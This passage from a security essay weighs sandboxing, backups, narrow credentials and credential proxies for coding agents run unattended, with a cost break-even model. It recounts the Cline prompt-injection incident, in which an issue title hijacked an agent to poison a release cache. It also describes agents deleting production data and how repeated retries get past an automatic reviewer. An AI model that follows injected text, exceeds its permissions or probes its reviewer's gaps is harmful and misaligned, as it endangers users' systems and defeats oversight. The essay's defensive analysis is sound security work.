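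A snapshot also saves uncommitted work, and taking one before going to bed takes the developer little time. But Yan's prototype discards its copy as soon as a command succeeds, so it would have discarded the copy after Gaubert's loop or `terraform destroy`, which both did what they were written to do. A useful snapshot has to last until somebody has checked the work and be stored where the agent can't delete it. Restoring it also discards any good work the agent has done since.

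Yan acknowledges that a snapshot can't undo a request to another system. He suggests pairing such a request with one that reverses it, so that an agent that starts a cloud server can also shut it down. This works for things the agent has created, but it can't restore a deleted database unless a backup exists.

Remote systems therefore need backups that the agent's credentials can't delete. AWS found a copy of alexeyondata's database that he couldn't see, and restored it after 24 hours. The faster support he bought added about 10% to his cloud bill. He has since set up separate backups and an automatic nightly test that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. The test then stops the database, so he pays mainly for storage. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data, and now waits 48 hours before any deletion, whether requested through its website or by a program.

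Narrow credentials can prevent the loss. The PocketOS token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also issues tokens limited to a single project and environment. Using these means creating and renewing more tokens, and an agent that lacks a permission will have to stop. Separate infrastructure costs money, but sometimes very little. Claude had advised alexeyondata to keep his new website apart from the production systems, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

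Backups and version control can't undo a leak. If the agent sends a secret key to a public site, the developer can only replace the key and hope nobody has used it. Network limits are worth more in an overnight run because a key that leaks at the start may be exposed for hours.

For changes to live systems, alexeyondata now has the agent generate a plan, reads it, and runs every command himself. This rules out unattended deployment, but the agent can still do most of an overnight job. It can write the code, test it against a disposable database, and leave the plan for the developer to read in the morning.

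## Remote and headless runs

On a laptop, an agent can show a permission prompt and pause until the developer answers. A headless run has nowhere to show the prompt, so someone has to decide beforehand which commands the agent may use and which addresses it may contact. If a request isn't covered by those decisions, the agent program has to refuse it, pass it to another decision-maker, or end the run.

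### When nobody can approve an action

Claude Code starts headless runs in manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. In a headless run, manual mode denies every call that would normally need approval, and the agent continues without it. If a developer asks for a fix to `auth.ts` but forgets to allow edits and `npm test`, the agent may describe the bug without fixing it. Anthropic lists remedies including allow rules, a program that answers the approval requests, and auto mode. For build servers, it offers a mode that never waits for input and permits little beyond reading the project and running pre-approved commands.

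In auto mode, the reviewer decides whether to block an action, and the agent receives each refusal with an instruction to find a safer way. Anthropic's original design, from March 2026, also set a limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in total. An interactive session that reached either limit asked the user, while a headless run ended because there was nobody to ask. In current versions, interactive sessions still ask the user at either limit, but headless runs continue and only the blocked action fails.

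The change saves work when the reviewer blocks actions by mistake. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which is about twenty mistaken blocks in 5,000 ordinary actions. Mistakes can also cluster. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so it might repeatedly block the same harmless upload to a company server. Ending the run would then lose the rest of the night's work.

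But Anthropic had also intended the limit to stop a hijacked or overeager agent that kept pushing for the same result. Such an agent can now keep trying all night. If the reviewer missed 17% of harmful attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty 98% of the time. These figures are too high, because a reviewer that blocks one command will probably block a close variant. Still, a fixed boundary is more useful in a run that no longer stops after repeated refusals.

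In an interactive auto mode session, Claude Code asks before the agent's file tools first read something outside the working directories. In a headless run, where nobody is present to answer, it skips that prompt and allows the read. Anyone who keeps secrets elsewhere on the machine should turn on the setting that blocks such reads.

OpenAI makes many of these decisions in advance for its own engineers (OpenAI, 2026). Its network policy allows expected sites, bans others such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Rules let Codex view pull requests and read cluster logs outside the sandbox without asking for approval, and administrators prevent users from turning the sandbox off. In a headless run, a request to contact an unfamiliar site has to go to a reviewer or fail. A supervised trial run is a good way to learn which sites the job needs.

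### Three places to run an agent unattended

Coding agents can run unattended in three places, which start with very different levels of protection. The first is a build server, often called CI (continuous integration), which automatically builds and tests each change to a project. The second is a cloud machine managed by the agent's provider. The third is the developer's own computer, left on overnight.

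| Where the agent runs | Isolation it usually has | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build server | A fresh machine for each job | Limits on outgoing connections, and separation from release secrets and the internal network |
| Hosted cloud agent | A separate virtual machine and, in Anthropic's case, a network allowlist and a credential proxy | Protection for secrets in the repository or environment variables |
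| Developer's own computer | Only what the agent's default settings provide | Read limits, a strict allowlist, and someone to answer prompts |

Remote and headless runs can expose valuable secrets. Moving an agent from a developer's laptop to a build server protects the laptop but can put more important systems at risk. The server doesn't hold the developer's SSH keys, but it may hold the token that publishes the company's software. If it is inside the company network, it may also have access to test databases and internal dashboards.

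Claude Code's reviewer covers some of these dangers. By default, it blocks attempts to request credentials from the cloud service that hosts the machine, read the host's own certificates, or scan neighbouring containers. A firewall rule blocks the network attempts more dependably.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, that started Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the project's own account, explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent, which could run shell commands. The issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt.

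The job did have some isolation. It ran on a disposable machine, and its GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues but not push changes. Security researcher Adnan Khan notes in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed was an Anthropic API key.

However, the job shared a cache of reusable files with the jobs that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could plant files there that a release job would later run. The release jobs held tokens for publishing to npm and two editor extension marketplaces, and Khan found that these tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases.

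Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, obeyed it every time. The hostile code was in a package's install script, so the model could not inspect it before it ran.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and, after several unanswered follow-ups, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

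The new version added an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, without the user's consent. That version was the current release for about eight hours. Rizwan says the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data, and that the editor extensions were unaffected. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that he also considered the overall impact low. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a much more harmful version.

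Khan saw signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the issue agent the thief's most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm that the thief had used it.

A stronger virtual machine would have done little against the route Khan described, because the attacker didn't need to escape from the one in use. A strict network allowlist might have blocked access to the cache, depending on which GitHub addresses it left open. The best and easiest limit was to remove the agent's shell and its permission to edit files, since an agent that only sorts issues needs neither. Khan recommended this, and also keeping shared caches out of any job that can publish a release. The second change would have protected the publishing tokens from this route even if an attacker had taken over the agent.

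Cline has since removed caches from the jobs that handle publishing credentials and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. A team whose agent has to run tests can't adopt those last two limits, but it can run the agent in a job with no publishing secrets. It can then publish from a separate job that has no agent and uses no files from the agent's job until a person has reviewed them.

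### What a hosted session can reach

Anthropic's cloud sessions are more isolated than Cline's job was. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session starts in a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository. The default network setting allows access to package registries, GitHub and the services that cloud development tools use. A developer can instead choose no network access, full access or a custom list.

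The "none" network setting still allows some traffic. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, and Claude Code can contact Anthropic's API, which Anthropic warns may let data leave the virtual machine. Connectors, which give the agent access to outside services, also bypass the allowlist because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. An agent set to "none" could therefore send data to a company's document store through a connector.

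The clone includes any secrets committed to the repository. If Claude Code uploads a local copy instead of cloning from GitHub, on Macs and Linux it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env`, but still includes the committed versions. On Windows, it uploads changes to tracked files whatever their names. Any command can also read the environment variables that a developer adds to the cloud environment.

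A cloud agent can also affect other systems through its comments. Claude's auto-fix feature responds to failed tests and review comments on a pull request, and it posts replies under the user's GitHub account. Some projects automatically deploy software when a particular comment appears. Anthropic advises checking for this before turning on auto-fix, since a reply could start a deployment that the virtual machine's limits don't cover.

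Companies can also run these sessions on their own machines, but they are then responsible for the isolation, network limits and git credentials. A developer therefore can't tell which protections are in place from the term "cloud session" alone.

### How a credential proxy handles a push

Once the agent has repaired auth.ts in a session hosted by Anthropic, it needs to send the change to GitHub. It can do this without ever holding the developer's GitHub token:

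1. The developer connects a GitHub account before the session, and Anthropic stores the credential in encrypted form on its own servers.
2. The session's virtual machine receives a short-lived credential that is limited to that session.
3. The agent runs `git push`, and git sends the change with the limited credential to a proxy outside the virtual machine.
4. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the destination. It allows a push only to the session's current working branch.
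5. If the push passes, the proxy swaps the limited credential for the real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

A hijacked agent could still push bad code to its working branch, so a person has to review the branch before merging it. But the agent couldn't use git to push to the main branch unless that was its working branch, whereas with an ordinary GitHub token it might.

The proxy also limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session, but it doesn't restrict which repositories a user can attach. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* describes a test in which a user selected four repositories in the settings of Claude's GitHub app and could still start sessions on others. A company that wants to keep a repository out of cloud sessions has to restrict access in GitHub itself.

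Other services need a similar arrangement. Anthropic's documentation from July 2026 told users not to put API keys in cloud environments, which had no dedicated store for secrets. Anthropic has since added one, which attaches a key to matching requests after they leave the session. Those requests come from Anthropic's network, so the service must accept connections from the internet. A test database reachable only through a company VPN can't use this feature.

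The same method works on a developer's own computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that gives the sandbox a placeholder key and puts the real one into outgoing requests. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, offers its customers a version of this, but its *Injecting secrets into requests* says it works only for encrypted web requests.

A secrets manager can't replace the proxy if the job copies the secret into the agent's environment, as build servers commonly do. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read it there. If a team can't use a proxy, it should give the agent a credential with very few permissions. OpenAI does this with the key that connects a sandbox to its service. The agent can read the key, but the key authorises only that connection.

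### The developer's own computer, left running

An agent on an unattended laptop has the same access it had when the developer was at the keyboard. Anthropic's Remote Control feature lets the developer steer the session from a phone if they are awake, but the commands still use the laptop's files and network.

Claude Code has some safeguards for unanswered prompts. In auto and bypass modes, if the agent tries to delete the home directory with `rm`, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if no one answers within two minutes. After three such prompts go unanswered, it refuses further attempts immediately. Anthropic added a more general setting on 6 November 2026 that denies the action when any prompt goes unanswered and lets the agent continue.

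These safeguards keep the job running, but they don't replace a sandbox. The deletion check recognises only certain forms of `rm` and `rmdir`, so the agent could delete the same files with a Python script. An unattended laptop needs a strict allowlist and blocked reads outside the project, among other limits, to replace those a person might have set. Running the agent on a spare computer keeps the laptop's files out of reach, but the spare is usually on the same home or office network.

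### Why isolation is cheaper here

Much of the work of isolating an agent on a laptop is rebuilding the developer's working environment inside a container or virtual machine. On a build server, the team has already done this work. Any job may start on an empty machine, so the project has a script that installs its tools and starts its test database. Many of the problems that users of laptop sandboxes reported came from moving files in and out by hand or opening a port to preview the website, and nobody needs to do either on a build server.

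Hosted agents can reuse much of the same setup. Anthropic's virtual machines come with common programming tools, and a setup script can install the rest before the agent starts. Starting a microVM typically takes a fraction of a second, but the session must also clone the repository and may have to run the script. Anthropic saves the result for later sessions only if the script finishes in roughly five minutes. A longer script could noticeably delay every small repair, but would matter little in a job that runs all night.

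Anthropic doesn't charge separately for the virtual machine that runs a cloud session. Cloud sessions count towards the same usage limits as a subscriber's other work with Claude, and running several at once uses up those limits faster. A company that hosts the sessions itself must pay for the machines and the staff who secure them.

Exceptions cause more trouble when nobody is there to approve them. But a build job usually repeats the same steps, so its list of exceptions should stop changing after a few runs. One-off overnight projects benefit less from repetition, so a short supervised trial is most useful for them.

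## Calculating when a sandbox pays

Most runs would do no harm without a sandbox, but the sandbox adds overhead to every run. The losses it prevents are rare, and some are very large. A developer can write down the quantities that determine whether a sandbox is worth using in ten minutes, although several of them will be guesses.

### The break-even loss

The calculation covers one run and uses these quantities:

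- p is the chance that the agent, or code it starts, attempts something harmful during the run.
- m is the share of those attempts that the other safeguards miss.
- s is the share of the remaining loss that the sandbox prevents.
- L is the average loss when a harmful action goes through.
- F is the cost of setting up the sandbox, spread over N runs.
- f is the friction in each run, such as failed commands and time spent on exceptions.
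- g is the value of the time the sandbox saves in each run.

Here p is the chance of harm over the whole run, rather than from a single action as in the earlier discussion of long runs. A longer run therefore has a higher p.

Without the sandbox, the expected loss from a run is p × m × L. The sandbox removes the share s of that loss, so it pays when

p × m × s × L > F/N + f − g

Dividing both sides by p × m × s gives the break-even loss, the average loss above which the sandbox pays:

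L = (F/N + f − g) / (p × m × s)

This is a simplified form of a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original model finds the best amount to spend by weighing the fall in expected loss against the money spent. For the two patterns of diminishing returns that Gordon and Loeb studied, that amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. A sandbox with an s of 0.7 breaks even when it costs 70% of the expected loss. A developer whose sandbox only just breaks even should therefore look for something cheaper that removes most of the same risk.

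Suppose setup takes four hours at $100 an hour, and the developer then uses the sandbox for 500 runs, about two per working day for a year. Setup then costs $0.80 a run. Suppose also that friction averages one minute a run, for example because one run in twenty loses twenty minutes. That adds $1.67. If the sandbox saves no time, its total cost is $2.47 a run. In this example, it prevents 70% of the remaining loss.

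| Situation | p | m | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer checks actions | 1 in 10,000 | 11% | $321,000 |
| A person answers permission prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 86.4% | $41,000 |
| Nothing checks actions | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | $35,000 |
| Hostile code runs during an installation | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | $3,500 |

A good reviewer makes the sandbox about nine times harder to justify, while a person who approves prompts without checking them hardly changes the result. In the bottom row, m is 100% because any approval comes before the hostile code starts. The p of 1 in 1,000 suits runs where an attack is a real possibility, and p is much lower for routine installations.

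### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

The best-measured input is m, the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses. The 11% and 86.4% come from Anthropic's study of paid testers, who had nothing of their own at stake. In other tests, the reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions, which gives a break-even loss of $208,000, and 81% of harmful actions when users gave vague instructions about servers, which gives $44,000.

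Some of the friction has been measured. Delays to individual commands hardly matter, because the 1.82 seconds that Yan's prototype added to an installation is worth five cents. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, switching from the middle setting to the strict one added 1 to 47 cents of model use per task. Failed tasks can cost more. If two more runs in a hundred fail and each takes half an hour to finish by hand, the average run costs $1 more.

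The value of p is a guess because nobody publishes both the number of harmful runs and the total number of runs. Anthropic's figures for serious harm cover only sessions that its safety system had flagged.

The value of s is also a guess. Yan's prototype blocked all 20 destructive commands in one test, but those commands were already on its list of commands to block. The ten overeager actions that Anthropic described from its own use are a better guide. An ordinary sandbox would probably have stopped two of them, and three more if the developer had chosen the right settings. If all ten would have done equal damage, s was between 0.2 and 0.5. Against a malicious package that must contact its author's server, s could be well above 0.7.

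The next table starts from the $321,000 case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Less favourable value | Break-even loss | More favourable value | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 in 100,000 | $3.2 million | 1 in 1,000 | $32,000 |
| m | 5% | $706,000 | 81% | $44,000 |
| s | 0.2 | $1.1 million | 0.9 | $249,000 |
| Friction | 5 minutes | $1.2 million | 10 seconds | $140,000 |
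| Number of runs | 50 | $1.3 million | 5,000 | $227,000 |

The chance of harm matters most because it is so uncertain. Setup matters a great deal to someone who will use an agent only 50 times, but very little to a daily user. Friction is the easiest input for developers to measure, and reducing it from a minute to ten seconds more than halves the break-even loss.

### When the time saved covers the cost

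If g is larger than F/N + f, the sandbox saves more than it costs, even if it never prevents a loss. In the example, it has to save more than $2.47, or 89 seconds, per run. Removing nine permission prompts that take ten seconds each would be enough.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) found the same pattern with other controls on agents. The paper calculated how much a wrongly accepted result would have to cost for each control to pay for itself. This break-even cost was negative in 10 of 12 comparisons, even at the lowest value the paper placed on a successful task, because the control raised the success rate enough to cover its own cost. One configuration cost more and lowered the success rate on high-risk tasks, so it paid for itself only if mistakes were expensive.

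The formula assumes that the other safeguards stay in place, but a sandbox that replaces prompts saves time by removing one of them. If sandboxed commands run without prompts, the expected loss changes from p × m × L to p × (1 − s) × L. With s at 0.7, the developer is safer only if they were missing more than 30% of harmful commands.

The paid testers missed 86.4%, so people like them would be much safer with the sandbox. A careful developer who misses only 20% would take on more risk with the sandbox but save time. If it saves that developer seven minutes a run, worth $11.67, the sandbox is still worth using as long as the average loss is below about $920,000. Above that, the developer should keep approving commands by hand, at least those that affect production systems.

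Users of an automatic reviewer have few prompts to remove, so their g is close to zero.

### Five kinds of run

These inputs are rough, and a developer should replace them with their own where possible.

| Run | p | m | s | Cost per run | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short supervised edit of one's own code, with a reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 0.7 | $2.47 | $321,000 |
| Installing new packages on a laptop with cloud keys | 1 in 16,000 | 100% | 0.7 | $2.47 | $56,000 |
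| Testing a stranger's repository | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.7 | $2.47 | $3,500 |
| Overnight run, with a reviewer | 1 in 50 | 17% | 0.3 | $5.80 | $5,700 |
| Build-server agent, with publishing moved to a separate job | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 0.9 | $0.26 | $29,000 |

**A short supervised edit** doesn't justify much setup. If the laptop holds no production keys and the developer has a backup, the worst likely outcome is a wiped computer. Three days spent rebuilding it would cost $2,400, less than 1% of the break-even loss. Committing the code first and keeping the automatic reviewer on take less work than setting up a sandbox and can substitute for it. But if the product's sandbox is already on and the tests pass inside it, there is no reason to turn it off. A developer who approves every command by hand may also want a sandbox to save time.

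**Installing packages on a laptop with cloud keys** is the hardest case to settle. The 1 in 16,000 figure is the earlier upper estimate of about 1.6% a year, spread over 250 installations. The lower estimate is about 1 in 260,000 per installation, which raises the break-even loss above $900,000.

Stolen keys can cause losses above or below $56,000. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a three-person software firm, which usually spent $180 a month, was charged that amount in 48 hours. In a forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, another user says the charges accrued in about 40 minutes. The victims reported both figures themselves, and neither report mentions a coding agent.

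A built-in process sandbox may cost much less than assumed in the table. With fifteen minutes of setup and ten seconds of friction, it costs $0.33 a run and breaks even at about $7,500. At that cost, it is easier to justify than a virtual machine, and it is a reasonable choice for this laptop if the developer blocks reads of the key files and keeps the allowlist short.

Cheaper controls would change the result again. If a one-week delay on new versions stops nine in ten malicious releases, the break-even point rises to about $75,000 even for the cheap sandbox. A limit on the key itself may be better still. Tom's Hardware notes that Google AI Studio lets business users set quotas, while users of Google's Vertex AI can set budget alerts, which warn about spending but don't stop it. If a quota caps the damage at $500, the sandbox can prevent at most $500 of damage on that key.

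**Testing a stranger's repository** easily justifies a sandbox if the repository arrived unsolicited. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues planted hostile code, 45.5% of attacks succeeded during test runs, so a p of 1 in 1,000 assumes that about one such repository in 450 is hostile. That rate seems cautious but reasonable for an unexpected zip file, though it is far too high for a well-known project. At that p, even the $6,000 theft exceeds the break-even loss.

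The value of a stronger tier depends on how much protection it adds beyond the process sandbox. Suppose a virtual machine raises s from 0.7 to 0.95 and takes three more minutes, worth $5. It is worth using if the average loss is above $5 / (0.001 × 0.25), or $20,000. Many work laptops hold something worth more than that. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, recommend a microVM for code from untrusted users, along with a way to detect attempts to break out. They add that a microVM containing AWS credentials is hardly safer than a container with the same credentials. Their post is on a security company's blog, but readers can keep credentials out of a microVM without buying anything.

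**An overnight run** has a high p because it contains many actions. With 2,000 actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, p is about 1 in 50. The table uses a low s because overeager agents often misuse access that their task requires. It also adds $5 of friction, assuming that one run in ten fails and each failure takes up half an hour the next morning.

The sandbox then pays for itself at $5,700, or at less than $1,000 if the agent runs in bypass mode. A process sandbox with a strict allowlist is worthwhile here, and a disposable machine is better if the project already has a script to set one up. But when s is 0.3, most of the remaining loss gets past the sandbox, so narrow credentials and a backup the agent can't delete may prevent more of it.

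Renting the machine can be a large part of an agent's cost. *TideSand* (2026) found that, in one benchmark, processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. A developer who already pays for a build server, or whose hosted agent includes the machine, can ignore most of this expense.

**A build-server agent with publishing rights** has the strongest case for isolation, but a stronger virtual machine is the wrong choice because the job usually starts on a fresh machine already, and the dangerous token is inside it. Moving publishing into a separate job with no agent is a better control. If the move takes a day of work worth $800 and adds ten cents of delay to each of 5,000 runs, it breaks even at $29,000.

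The loss can be far larger than that. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a worm in npm packages probably led to the theft of about $8.5 million from 2,520 cryptocurrency wallets. Trust Wallet says the worm exposed its developers' GitHub secrets, which led the attacker to a key for the Chrome Web Store. The attacker used the key to upload a tampered browser extension without the company's usual review. At that loss, separating the jobs would pay even if only one run in 29 million led to a theft.

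### Rare, very large losses

L has to be an average over the same events that p counts, so published loss figures are easy to misuse. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) gives a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million for reported security incidents from 2015 to 2024. Using that mean in the reviewer example makes the sandbox worth $108 a run, which is far too high for a developer whose most likely loss is a deleted folder.

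Suppose a company has 50 developers who each make 500 runs a year. If p is 1 in 10,000 and a reviewer misses 11% of harmful actions, about one gets through every four years. Cyentia Institute puts the chance of a publicly known incident at 8.4% a year for a company in the information sector, or about one every twelve years from all causes. Even if agents caused all of those incidents, most of the harmful actions that got through would have to be too minor to report. The data mostly predate coding agents, so agents could raise the total, but L still has to be the average loss from the same actions that p counts.

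It is better to calculate the expected losses from small and large harms separately and add them. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes a $2,000 loss and one in ten million causes a $14 million loss. The small losses add $0.20 to the expected loss per run and the large losses add $1.40, for a total of $1.60. Seven-eighths of that total depends on an event that the developer has almost no way to estimate.

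More data may not fix this. Maillart and Sornette (2008) found in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* that the chance of a data breach losing at least V personal identities fell roughly in proportion to 1/V^0.7. Because the exponent is below 1, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of the recorded breaches keeps rising as the record grows. Real losses have a limit, because a company can lose only the data it holds. A developer can therefore estimate the most they could lose and use that as a ceiling.

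The formula also treats a certain loss of $1 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. The difference matters to the three-person firm with the $82,314 bill, whose owner said it would go bankrupt if Google insisted on payment. Such a firm can reasonably pay more than the break-even price for a sandbox, as people do for insurance.

### Harm to other people, and attacks that come together

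The wallet owners in the Trust Wallet theft had no say in how the company's developers protected their keys. If L includes only the developer's own losses, the formula undervalues any control that protects customers. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises a later version of the Gordon-Loeb model that also counts losses to outsiders. Including them raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value. This increase is almost nothing for an agent that edits a private prototype, but it may be most of the justified spending for an agent that publishes software.

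Attacks also come in clusters. Callegaro and colleagues model them with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In their illustrative simulation, each attack leads to 0.6 further attacks on average, which makes the long-run rate 2.5 times the rate without this effect.

The break-even formula still holds when incidents cluster, as long as p is the true average over all runs, but that average poorly describes any particular week. A developer who updates a compromised package while the bad version is available is almost certain to get it. The same version may reach fifty colleagues at once, and replacing every key in a company is much worse than replacing one person's. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents involving several organisations at $90 million and finds that supply-chain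 compromises caused the largest losses.

Attackers also choose targets based on how well they are defended. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that spending based on the original version is generally too low. This matters most for publishing tokens and other targets that someone would plan to attack, and less for an agent's honest mistakes, which aren't directed at weak defences.

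### How far the loss figures can be trusted

Few incidents have a recorded cost. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, studied a commercial database of 132,126 events and found a recorded loss for 4,667 of them, or 3.53%. Among the malicious data breaches with a recorded loss, the mean loss was $22 million and the median was $0.5 million.

Estimates also differ for smaller companies. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report*, which uses insurance claims, gives an average cost of $325,000 per incident for organisations with revenue below $2 billion. Only 0.7% of their claims reached $5 million. Cyentia Institute, which uses public reports, finds that 5% of incidents at companies with revenue below $100 million cost more than $9.1 million. Small incidents are more likely to produce an insurance claim than a news story, which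 probably explains much of the difference. The choice of source could change L by a factor of ten.

The likely loss also depends on the type of incident. Cyentia Institute estimates a recent median loss of $6,900 for accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders, compared with $1.3 million for system intrusions. When an overeager agent posts a report on a public site, the incident is closer to an accidental disclosure, while a stolen cloud key can lead to an intrusion.

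The formula is therefore most useful when a tenfold error would not change the answer. This is true of the supervised edit, where the likely loss is less than a hundredth of the break-even figure, and of separating the publishing job, where the wallet theft was almost 300 times the break-even figure. For the laptop with cloud keys, the estimates of p alone vary by more than a factor of ten, so it makes more sense to lower the cost of the sandbox, or the damage the keys can do, than to refine the estimate.

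### Sandboxing by default

Using the sandbox only for risky runs requires the developer to recognise them. Running `npm test` looks the same whether or not a package has just become malicious, and alexeyondata was watching when his agent deleted the production database. Once the sandbox is set up, leaving it on adds only friction and covers the runs the developer would have misjudged.

An example shows how much misjudgement matters. Suppose 50 of the year's 500 runs are risky, with a p of 1 in 1,000 and nothing to catch the harm, and the other 450 are ordinary runs with a reviewer. L is $82,314 for every run, and the sandbox is already set up. A developer who recognises all 50 risky runs should sandbox only those, because sandboxing the other 450 would add $752 of friction and prevent only $285 of expected loss.

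If the developer recognises only 40 of them, sandboxing everything adds $768 of friction but prevents $861 of expected loss, $576 of it from the ten runs the developer misjudged. Sandboxing by default is then better by $93. Deciding before each run also takes time, which makes the default slightly more attractive.

NVIDIA's mandatory controls apply to every run. To reduce friction, its team suggests that a company write exceptions in advance for known needs, such as reading one key for a code server, so that people have to approve only actions nobody foresaw. If the exceptions suit the project, people should rarely have to step in.

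One argument against sandboxing by default is that it interrupts work. People who find this annoying may turn the sandbox off. In Prasakis's survey, 9 of the 35 agent users who had never used a sandbox thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Some users keep the sandbox on but add exceptions until it stops very little. They still have most of the friction, but s is low, and they may also read commands less carefully because they believe the sandbox protects them.

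A developer could instead use the four hours of setup to replace a powerful token with a narrow one, set a spending limit and test a backup. These measures lower L for every run, and they also help when a thief or a colleague causes the damage. For a developer who hasn't taken them, they should usually come before a container or virtual machine that takes hours to configure. A built-in sandbox that takes fifteen minutes to set up is easier to justify, because there is time for both.

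The argument for sandboxing by default therefore depends heavily on friction. In the example with ten misjudged runs, the default is worthwhile if friction averages less than about 67 seconds a run. A developer can leave the sandbox on for a week or two, record the time lost, and compare the average per run with that figure. A process sandbox on a project with ordinary tools has a good chance of staying below it. A virtual machine that needs a restart whenever a test server picks a new port probably won't, so it is better kept for strangers' code and unattended work.
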